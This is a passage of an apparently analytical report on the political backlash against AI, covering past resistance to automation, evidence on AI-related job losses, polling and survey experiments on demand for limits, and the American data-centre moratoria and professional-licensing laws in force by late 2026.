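| Germany | Taxis are part of regulated public transport, with well-organised associations | Whether Uber may ignore rules that others obey | Courts stopped unlicensed drivers; Uber works with licensed hire-car firms |
| Sweden | No cap on taxi numbers since 1990 | Whether drivers pay their taxes | Uber ended its unlicensed service in 2016 and kept its licensed one |
| United States | Local rules and weak, divided taxi owners | Whether cities may deny consumers a popular service | Most cities and states legalised it |

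In the United States, Uber could mobilise its customers politically. When New York's mayor proposed to limit its growth in 2015, the company used its app to show passengers how long they would wait under the limit, and the city backed down. Three years later, after several drivers in financial trouble killed themselves, New York capped the number of licences and set minimum pay for app drivers. German taxi associations had allies in government and the courts, so Uber had much less chance to present the dispute as consumers against a cartel.

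The requirement that drivers hold a licence has lasted best. Uber left Hungary in 2016 and Denmark in 2017 because of stricter taxi laws, then returned to Hungary in 2024 and Denmark in 2025 by working with local taxi companies. South Korea effectively outlawed Tada, a popular van-hailing service, in 2020 after long protests by taxi drivers.

Limits on the number of app-booked cars have been less durable. Barcelona tried to allow only one for every thirty taxis, but in 2023 the EU court ruled that a city could not impose such a limit merely to keep taxis profitable. Some Australian states legalised the apps, then charged passengers a small levy on each trip to help compensate taxi owners whose licences had lost value.

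Pressure to relax these restrictions came from passengers, courts and Uber. Foreign competition did not undo them, because taxi rides cannot be imported.

### Dockers, writers and actors

Some unions have restricted automation by contract rather than by law. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockers on the American east and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024. The contract its members ratified in February 2025 prohibits fully automated equipment and sets conditions for introducing partly automated machinery. It also raises pay by 62% over six years and runs until September 2030. While president-elect, Donald Trump publicly supported the union, saying that automation saved too little to justify the harm to workers.

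Dockers have this power because a short strike can hold up a large share of a country's trade, and employers cannot move a port abroad. Shippers can send some cargo through Canada or Mexico, but it costs more. West coast dockers used this power differently in 1960, when they let employers mechanise more freely in exchange for a fund of about $29 million for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Many older dockers benefited, but there were far fewer jobs for the next generation once shipping containers arrived.

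Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, for 148 and 118 days respectively, and won contracts that limit the use of AI in film-making but do not ban it. Under the writers' contract, AI output does not count as a writer's work, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio also cannot make writers use AI, and must tell them if material it gives them came from AI. The actors' contract requires consent and payment before a studio creates or uses a digital copy of a performer.

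Both Hollywood contracts were for three years, so the unions had to bargain over AI again in 2026. The contracts bind only the companies that signed them. A producer abroad, or an amateur with a video generator, can make competing entertainment without following those rules. Films and scripts cross borders as easily as ribbons did, so these limits are more exposed to outside competition than the dockers' are.

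### India's driverless cars and California's lorries

Politicians have also promised to protect drivers before machines replaced any of them. Nitin Gadkari, India's transport minister, said in 2017 that the country would not allow driverless cars because they would take away jobs when so many people were unemployed. He repeated the promise in December 2023, saying that millions of drivers' jobs were at stake.

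Neither statement created a legal ban. Indian law already effectively kept driverless cars off ordinary roads by requiring a licensed driver, and a 2019 amendment lets the government exempt vehicles to promote research and innovation. A later minister could therefore reverse the policy without asking parliament to repeal anything. Gadkari also gave up little by making the promise, since no company was about to launch a driverless taxi service in India. The promise resembles the early bans on human cloning in this respect, so it is weak evidence that a government would give up a service people already used.

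California came closer to a binding restriction. In 2023 its legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained human in every heavy self-driving lorry. The state senate approved it by 36 votes to 2, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that regulators already had the authority they needed. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

### Which workers got what they wanted

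The workers who won restrictions usually controlled something that employers or governments needed, such as a port. Ribbon makers and taxi drivers also had laws that already limited who could do the work, so they could ask governments to enforce or extend them. The croppers had a law protecting them too, but Parliament repealed it. Labourers and weavers without such advantages turned to violence, which at best delayed the machines.

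Workers were compensated more often when they had a right that somebody could buy out. West coast dockers could trade away their work rules, and Australian taxi owners held licences with a market price. An office worker replaced by AI usually has neither. Doctors, lawyers and teachers are better placed because many countries already require a licence to do their work, so a government could protect them by refusing to license software.

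How long a restriction lasted depended heavily on whether the product could be traded across borders. Ribbons could be, and the bans on the loom collapsed even though the Empire had made them law throughout its territories. Taxi rides and the unloading of ships must be done locally, and limits on them have survived longer. Much of the work AI can do, such as translation, accounting or programming, is easier to send abroad than ribbons were.

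Only the ribbon loom and UberPop led to similar restrictions in many places, and both threatened one well-organised trade that had much the same legal privileges in each country. AI affects many occupations at once, so a backlash could involve far more voters, but they would have less in common. Taxi drivers in Madrid and Berlin could all demand that everyone who drives for money have a licence, whereas a translator, a call-centre worker and a graduate who cannot find a first job might each want something different from their government.

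## Whether job losses make voters want limits on AI

Job losses will lead to limits on AI only if AI takes jobs and people notice and blame it. People must also prefer limits to other remedies, such as retraining or cash payments, and care enough for the issue to affect how they vote. Most people in several rich countries already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and many want governments to regulate it. There is much less evidence that they want limits in order to protect jobs, or that they would change their vote to get them.

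### Has AI taken jobs yet?

The United States has about 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than the 33.4 million expected if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, add that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs.

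AI may explain only part of this. The report also cites higher interest rates and cuts by firms that hired heavily during the pandemic. But in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. That share barely changed in the wider economy, which suggests that AI played a role.

American employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts from January through October 2026, about a fifth of the year's total. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports this count from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks such announcements. Only 1,265 of the cuts came in October, compared with an average of about 13,300 a month from January to September. The figures depend on what companies choose to say. Kate Fortmueller, who studies labour in the film industry, told Newsweek that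 AI often seems to be a convenient excuse for cuts executives already wanted. Other companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

Economists at Goldman Sachs wrote in their outlook for 2027 that a wave of AI layoffs had not yet arrived. They expect American employers to hire and fire relatively few people through 2027, and they expect AI to displace more workers in later years.

Payroll records are better evidence than company announcements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews this study and a firm-level study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that the number of junior staff fell relative to senior staff in firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms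 hired fewer juniors.

A relative decline can be large even when few jobs have gone. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young workers' employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, does the same for older workers, and subtracts the second gap from the first. In an invented example, young employment falls by 1% in exposed jobs and rises by 5% in others, while older employment rises by 6% in exposed jobs and stays flat in others. The result is

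$$(-1-5)-(6-0)=-12$$

although the young have lost only 1% of their exposed jobs. The paper's estimate from an American household survey, which runs to September 2026, is of similar size, and it too found that the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed.

Factors other than AI may also be hurting young workers. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) notes that part of the decline in the payroll records began before generative AI, and that the decline shrinks after adjusting for education. Young workers in the same kinds of jobs suffered similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Another researcher, Tucker, found a 12.4% decline among Americans aged 22 to 24 but attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

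Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Denmark had a decline too, but it was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, where one would expect the largest effect if AI were the cause. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American occupations, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom.

### Why missing hires are hard to see

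Layoffs are easier to organize against than unfilled jobs. When a company dismisses 500 people, they know what happened, who decided it and who else lost a job. If it instead leaves 500 posts unfilled, thousands of applicants may be disappointed, but none of them can tell whether the cause was AI, a weak economy or a better candidate. They have no common employer to strike against, and many are too new to the workforce to belong to a union. The ribbon weavers and taxi drivers who won restrictions, by contrast, were already working in the trades they defended.

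Employees in the same occupations have less reason to protest on the applicants' behalf. In the American payroll records, employment of older workers in jobs exposed to AI kept growing, so a union that represents current staff may see little harm. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) contrasts these scattered losses with the factory closures that once devastated whole towns in the Midwest. American unions also represent few of the white-collar workers at risk.

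Many other voters are doing well. Another Burning Glass analysis, discussed in Guastella's *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (2026), found that the unemployment gap between workers with and without a university education had shrunk. Workers without a university education may have their best job market in years, and if employers are competing to hire them, they may well doubt that AI is destroying work.

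Young people have still become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier. Among all adults, 71% expected this. Some young people may have become more pessimistic because they struggled to find work, but AI's rapid improvement and the large increase in news coverage over those two years could also explain the change.

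### Blaming foreigners instead of machines

People worry about the country's jobs more than their own. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. In a more recent poll of working-class American voters, 62% thought AI would affect them or people close to them, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. That question also covered friends and family, so the two figures can't be used to measure a rise in personal worry.

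Even people who have lost work to machines may blame something else. In three experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than trade or immigration did, but the participants remained hostile to both, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people may worry more about globalisation than about automation because they associate globalisation with an identifiable group of outsiders. It also cites several studies which found that European workers more vulnerable to automation were more likely to support the radical right.

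The radical right has so far not turned this support into a campaign against AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and found that radical-right parties mostly joined conservatives and liberals in presenting AI as an opportunity and calling for wider use of it. If workers who lose out to AI vote for these parties because of immigration, they could end up with governments less willing to restrict AI.

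### Limits, regulation or compensation

People's views on regulating AI at work depend heavily on what happens to jobs. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a survey of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Sweden, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The survey asked whether they wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, and how strictly governments should regulate AI in the workplace under different scenarios for jobs and company profits.

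A majority in every country wanted the authority, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. This is weak evidence that voters want limits, because a regulator could allow almost everything. The scenarios provide better evidence. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI eliminated jobs without raising profits, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenarios changed opinions across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters responded as strongly as any other group.

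These results suggest that people object most to job losses from which nobody gains, and that demand for limits will stay moderate while total employment is growing. The fieldwork took place in spring 2024 according to the survey's summary, but between 2024 and 2025 according to its main text. Either way, people answered before most of the evidence of slower hiring appeared.

American polls find support for almost every remedy:

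- According to Fortune (2026), 80% wanted the government to start preparing workers for AI.
- In a survey by the polling firm Verasight, 57% of voters said the government should regulate AI significantly, including 54% of Republicans.
- Gizmodo describes a poll in which nearly 60% chose support for workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for innovation. In the same poll, 55% said technology companies should be financially responsible for the American jobs that AI eliminates.
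- In another survey, described by Ramamurti in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, people preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income.

Restriction and compensation overlap, because making companies pay for lost jobs would both compensate workers and discourage firms from replacing them. Some politicians want both, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a moratorium on new data centres and a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock to create a public fund. The main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, wants guarantees that AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts, and a ban on automated decisions to hire, fire or discipline staff. These demands would restrict how AI is deployed but leave companies free to develop more capable models.

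### Does fear of automation change what people want?

Polls show how many people support a policy, but not whether fear for jobs is the reason. Experiments can test this by prompting some participants, chosen at random, to think about automation and comparing their views with the others'.

Gallego and colleagues surveyed 3,100 people of working age in Spain in late 2018. They asked a third of them how technology would affect their job prospects, asked others about trade or environmental threats, and asked a final group none of these questions. In that final group, 66% wanted the government to speed up the adoption of new technology at work and fewer than 5% wanted to slow it down.

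A minority, about 19% of those asked about technology, expected it to harm their own prospects. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for slowing technology was 0.28 higher among the most worried people than among the least worried, after adjusting for age, income, occupation and other differences. But worried people showed no more support than others for higher unemployment benefits or social spending.

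To test cause and effect, Gallego and colleagues used people's backgrounds and political views to predict who would be pessimistic. When asked to think about technology, the people they expected to be pessimistic became more supportive of slowing it, but again no more supportive of redistribution. This is the best evidence for the backlash argument, because it suggests that some threatened workers would rather keep their jobs than be compensated for losing them.

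However, the wording of the questions may have helped produce this result. The questions on benefits and social spending mentioned higher taxes, while the question about slowing technology mentioned no drawback. Support for limits might have been lower if people had been told that wages or economic growth would suffer.

Other experiments had mixed results. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a reposted research column, reports that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, and plan to join a union. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), Zhang found that awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. Arntz and colleagues found that scientific information about automation reduced people's worries but shifted their policy demands in opposite directions, depending on their prior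 beliefs.

Experiments on AI itself have had equally mixed results. Zhang and Anil Menon told people to expect "transformative AI" at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed their support for measures such as retraining, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task they performed most often. The videos affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation but not for traditional redistribution, according to a summary in Battiston, Boffa and colleagues' *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026).

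The results may differ because a video of a machine doing a person's own work is more alarming than a forecast. If so, demand for limits could grow as more people watch AI do their jobs. But using AI can also reassure people. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a British experiment with 1,041 adults in which trying generative AI did not make participants feel more at risk and improved their opinion of it, though they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. People who use AI as a tool may therefore react very differently from people who see it presented as a replacement.

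### Would people vote on it?

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician. They then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether people would sign one of three petitions. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows changes from those levels in percentage points.

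| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to act, which may explain why parties avoid it. Their results are less discouraging for campaigners who want limits, because the pessimistic message they would use made people want intervention without changing their willingness to sign a petition. But about two months later, none of the messages had any measurable effect on policy views. Only about 3% of the sample signed a petition, and just over half of those signers chose the balanced one.

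Battiston and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Borwein and colleagues, which found that AI and automation increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers less than offshoring does. This matches Zhang's finding that people who learn about automation remain concerned about trade and immigration.

Chueri and Törnberg found that AI's effect on work came up in less than 1% of parliamentary speeches even in 2026, though the share had risen since 2023. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were to promote or invest in AI, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, 20.6% to train workers and 2.3% to compensate them. The 21.8% includes milder measures, such as giving workers a say in how employers use AI, so outright limits make up a smaller share.

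The radical left was the only party family that mainly called for regulating and restricting AI. Greens divided evenly between restricting and promoting it, and social democrats leaned towards promoting it. Parties in government were more likely than those in opposition to favour adoption, even after adjusting for party family. A party that calls for limits in opposition may therefore lose interest in them once it has to manage the economy.

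Voters seem to rank AI higher than politicians do. In a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026). But people can choose an issue from a list without thinking of it when they vote. AI Directory, summarising American reporting before the 2026 midterm elections, said that AI was not yet among the issues voters raised first. In an Ipsos poll, more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that AI development should slow down.

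Data centres affected some races in the midterms, and Garekar and Cameron connect opposition to the centres with anger over jobs. Residents also complained about electricity bills, water and noise, so their votes do not show how many people would vote to protect jobs.

The two American parties could still come to disagree about AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Borwein and colleagues, which found that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divisions. If one party took up limits on AI, they would be more likely to become law when that party won, but also more likely to be undone when it lost, as happened in Germany in 2010 when conservatives extended the lives of nuclear plants.

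### Is the demand common to many countries?

People in very different countries want AI regulated, but they disagree about what regulation should achieve. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or to companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time.

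| Country | Support for regulating AI | Preference for safety over innovation | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Among the highest | Strong | International |
| United States | Among the highest | Strong | No clear preference |
| Germany | Somewhat lower | Strong | International |
| Brazil | Somewhat lower | Weaker | International |
| South Africa | Among the lowest, but substantial | Weaker | International |
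| India | Among the lowest, but substantial | Modest | International |
| China | Among the highest | Not statistically significant | National |

Support for regulation is a poor measure of support for limits. The Chinese public, for example, was among the keenest on regulation but did not clearly prefer safety to innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may give more weight to growth because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of development. People who expect AI to make their country richer will probably accept more job losses before they demand limits.

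Fear for jobs may not be the main reason for any of this support. If people mainly feared for their own jobs, workers in the occupations most at risk should want regulation more than others do, but the survey found no significant differences between occupations. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign that worries about job displacement are widespread, but it could equally mean that people want AI regulated because of surveillance, accidents or war.

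People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, which means many voters who want AI regulated would rather have an international agreement than separate national limits. The exceptions were the United States and China, whose agreement would matter most.

So far, demand for limits on AI is common enough to produce new AI laws in many countries, but not similar limits that protect jobs. The clearest signs that AI is displacing workers come from one country and mostly concern young people starting office careers. Public opinion in Europe resembles that in the United States, but there is less evidence that European workers have lost jobs to AI. People in China and India have the weakest preference for safety, and China's government does not have to win competitive elections.

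A recession could change this quickly. Goldman Sachs's economists note that employment in routine occupations fell sharply in past recessions, especially after productivity booms, and did not recover. If employers in many countries laid off staff at the same time and replaced them with AI, the affected workers would be people who had lost their jobs rather than people who were never hired. The downturn would then be a common shock, like a reactor accident, but governments would also be under pressure to revive growth and might be reluctant to restrict a technology they expected to increase it.

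## Which restrictions the AI backlash has produced

By December 2026 the backlash against AI had produced hundreds of restrictions. Nearly all were American, and nearly all concerned data centres. No major government had capped the capabilities of AI models, and only a handful of measures protected jobs. The restrictions depended more on who could organise and which level of government could act easily than on what worried people most.

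### How anger becomes law

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that a policy's chances depend on whether its benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. Small groups with a lot at stake usually organise best, though European opponents of GM crops were an exception.

| Restriction | Who gains | Who pays | What Wilson's argument predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
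| Pause on a local data centre | Its neighbours | The developer, and AI users everywhere by a small amount | An open fight between two organised sides |
| Ban on AI doing a licensed job | Members of one profession | Clients, by a small amount each, and some software firms | The profession usually wins |
| General limits on replacing staff with AI | Workers and jobseekers in many occupations | Employers and AI companies | Failure, unless a politician takes up the cause or a scandal breaks |

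A town can often act most easily, because it already controls land use and bears almost none of the wider cost of a refusal. Suppose that blocking one data centre makes AI services $100 million more expensive for Americans. A town of 30,000 people would bear about $9,000 of that. It would also give up property tax and construction work, which may be worth far more, but it can weigh those against noise and electricity bills without considering AI at all. A national government bears the whole $100 million, and may also fear falling behind a rival.

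AI companies have had more success with national governments than with towns. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million, according to Chatham House. France shows how a single firm can change a government's position. Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules about 18 months later. In between, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the act could kill the company.

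### Restrictions in force

The table lists the main measures of 2025 and 2026 and the reasons governments gave for them.

| In effect from | Place | Measure | Type | Stated motive | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | EU | Bans on some uses, such as reading workers' emotions | Deployment | Safety and fundamental rights | Yes |
| March 2025 | New York State | Mass-layoff notices must say whether automation is a cause | Deployment (disclosure only) | Tracking job losses | Yes, but the answer has no consequences |
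| August 2025 | Illinois | AI may not provide therapy | Deployment | Protecting patients and therapists' jobs | Yes |
| September 2025 | China | Labels on AI-generated content | Deployment | Misinformation and fraud | Yes |
| October 2025 | Italy | Professionals may use AI only as support for their own work | Deployment | Clients' trust | Yes, without a specific penalty |
| December 2025 | Ireland | New data centres must supply power to match their demand | Infrastructure | Security of the grid | Yes |
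| January 2026 | California | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents | Development (no cap) | Catastrophic risk | Yes |
| January 2026 | South Korea | Labels, and duties for high-impact AI | Deployment | Trust, alongside growth | Yes, but no fines for at least a year |
| February 2026 | India | Labels on synthetic media and fast removal of illegal content | Deployment | Deepfakes | Yes |
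| April 2026 | China | A court rejects AI as grounds for a dismissal | Deployment | Existing labour law | On the parties |
| July 2026 | New York State | Pause on state permits for large data centres | Infrastructure | Power, water, air and noise | Yes, temporarily |
| August 2026 | Texas | Pause on data-centre approvals | Infrastructure | Strain on the grid, then environmental effects | Yes, temporarily |
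| September 2026 | United States | Accord on safety teams and outside auditors | Development (no cap) | Safety | No |
| November 2026 | American towns and counties | Bans, pauses and zoning limits on data centres | Infrastructure | Bills, water, land and noise | Mostly; some votes were advisory |

The backlash contributed little to some of these measures. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before most voters had used a chatbot, and China began requiring labels on some synthetic media in 2023.

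### The American data-centre revolt

American opposition to data centres was already affecting state elections in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that voters and candidates objected to the centres' tax breaks, their use of power and water, and how few local jobs they bring. In Georgia, anger over utility bills helped Democrats win two seats that year on the five-member commission that regulates electricity prices.

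Local bans then multiplied. Chang (2026) reports in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that towns and counties had adopted more than 300 bans or moratoria since 2023, the vast majority of them in the first half of 2026. By early October the number was nearly 500, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The two counts may use different methods, but the rise is too large for that alone to explain.

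At first most councils responded to a particular project. By September many were acting before any developer had applied, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). A pause can also give a council bargaining power, since it can ask for more in return for resuming applications. Developers have challenged restrictions in court. One is suing Lordstown, Ohio, over a $3.6 billion project, claiming that the village changed its rules after receiving the application, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*

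New York was the first state to impose a statewide pause on large data centres. Its legislature passed a one-year freeze in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill would take too long to work through and signed an executive order on 14 July instead. The order stops state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, roughly the demand of a small city, until officials finish a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline.

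Few other states followed. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and legislators hesitant in August, though most states had at least one local pause by then. Maine's governor had vetoed a similar bill. Florida took the milder step of barring utilities from passing data centres' costs on to ordinary customers, according to The Week's *The data center backlash*.

Texas was the exception. Electoral pressure there can be dated to July, when Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, called on the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium. On 3 August Abbott halted approvals until officials had audited every data centre seeking a connection to the grid. In September he extended the pause to environmental permits, but he still lost the election. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes the September extension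 as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the vote.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 results went against development. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in five Ohio communities and bans on data centres above 25 megawatts in four others. A Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

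Several of the Ohio measures won more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A network of campaign groups funded by AI investors and executives had spent millions on races across the country, with little effect. Money may help less in a local referendum than in a legislature because residents can judge the project for themselves.

The backlash continued after the election. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium within a week, although no developer had applied to build a very large data centre there. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses, so Maine could soon adopt the policy its outgoing governor vetoed.

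### Power prices or jobs?

Local governments rarely mention job losses when they explain these restrictions. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the official reasons in several cities. Memphis listed demands on electricity and water, wastewater, traffic, noise, vibration and air quality, among other concerns. Marshalltown, Iowa, gave a similar list, and Boise cited power, water and land. None of the three mentioned that AI might replace workers.

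Official reasons may understate fears about jobs. A council can defend a zoning rule in court by citing noise or water use, but probably not job losses elsewhere. Polls avoid that problem. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey before the election, 77% of Americans worried that data centres would raise electricity costs, and half feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. Fear for jobs was therefore widespread enough to have added support for restrictions, even though it was less common than worry about electricity.

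amerex, in *The data center backlash and the economic politics of AI*, suggests how the two might combine. Ordinary people cannot stop companies from developing AI, but they can demand limits on a building in their own town. On this view, the data centre is a substitute target for people whose real complaint is about AI itself.

The locations of the bans fit this view but do not confirm it. Tilton (2026) reports in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that most bans are in metropolitan areas, even though more new facilities are going to rural areas. Metropolitan areas have more office workers with reason to fear AI, but they also have more people living close to each site. A better test would be whether people who fear for their jobs oppose data centres more than neighbours who have the same electricity bills but no such fear.

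Candidates mostly campaigned on the cost of living. In Texas, the Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico, promised to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that was projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. In Georgia, Democrats won a third seat on the electricity commission and took control of it. If power prices are the main grievance, a utility could weaken the opposition by charging data centres more, and the loss of office jobs would not revive it.

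### How much construction the bans have stopped

The restrictions had delayed very little construction by October 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres in areas with a moratorium. It expected delays to only three of these projects, which total about 2.3 gigawatts, or 11%. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares this with the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. Most moratoria did not cover the project's site, did not apply to the permit it needed, or would expire before they could delay it.

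The same gaps exist at the state level. New York's order exempts projects whose applications were already complete and does not affect local permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. The Texas environmental pause, which SemiAnalysis left out of its estimate, may also have had gaps. Baddour's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026) reports that two campaign groups identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order. The Texas environmental regulator says it complied.

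J.P. Morgan strategist Stephanie Aliaga, quoted by Cameron, cautioned after the midterms that earlier efforts to slow construction had either been temporary or "struggled to advance". Aliaga still expects political resistance to cause longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays. Some of the November results may last longer than the earlier pauses. Memphis's council split 6–6 over an 18-month pause and then adopted one of only 135 days, whereas a ban in an Ohio town's charter stays until voters amend it.

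A national halt is unlikely, partly because Congress will not ignore competition with China the way a town can. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium that would last until national safeguards exist, but McDowell News' *Data center issue splits Dems ahead of midterms* reports that it has divided Democrats. Morgan Stanley analysts expect Washington to keep supporting construction because a moratorium would weaken the United States against China, according to Fortune (2026).

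### Data centres abroad

Other countries restricted data centres before the current boom in AI. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because of their power use, and resumed in 2022 with stricter efficiency requirements. Ireland's grid operator effectively closed the Dublin area to new data centre connections from about 2021. By 2024, data centres used more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity. The rule of December 2025 replaced the closure with a requirement that new data centres provide their own power supply.

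The Dutch case most resembles the American revolt. Meta planned a very large data centre in the farming town of Zeewolde. The national government paused permits for such sites in February 2022, a local party that opposed the project won the municipal election in March, and Meta gave up the project that summer. The Netherlands later confined very large data centres to a few locations. All this happened before ChatGPT's release, so neither AI nor its effect on jobs can explain it.

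Outside the United States, governments are competing to attract data centres. India's budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers from Indian data centres. Britain has created special zones to speed up construction. Data centres face local opposition in many countries, but it has not produced a wave of bans like the American one. In Chile, for example, a court's concern about water led Google to redesign a project.

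### Laws and rulings that protect jobs

The few measures that protect workers from AI rely on disclosure, licensing, dismissal law or union contracts. Disclosure has achieved the least. New York has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. By early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices, and none had ticked the box for automation. An employer that ticks it gains nothing and may attract bad publicity. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in November 2025 would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the federal government, but Congress has not passed it.

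Licensing rules have been easier to pass, as Wilson's argument would lead us to expect. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work. The state's regulator said the law would protect therapists' jobs as well as patients. Illinois also requires that a qualified person teach every community-college course. Italy's law is broader, covering lawyers, accountants and other professionals nationwide. They may use AI to support their work but not to do most of it, and must tell clients when they use it. The rule binds professionals and barely addresses people who ask a chatbot instead of hiring a lawyer.

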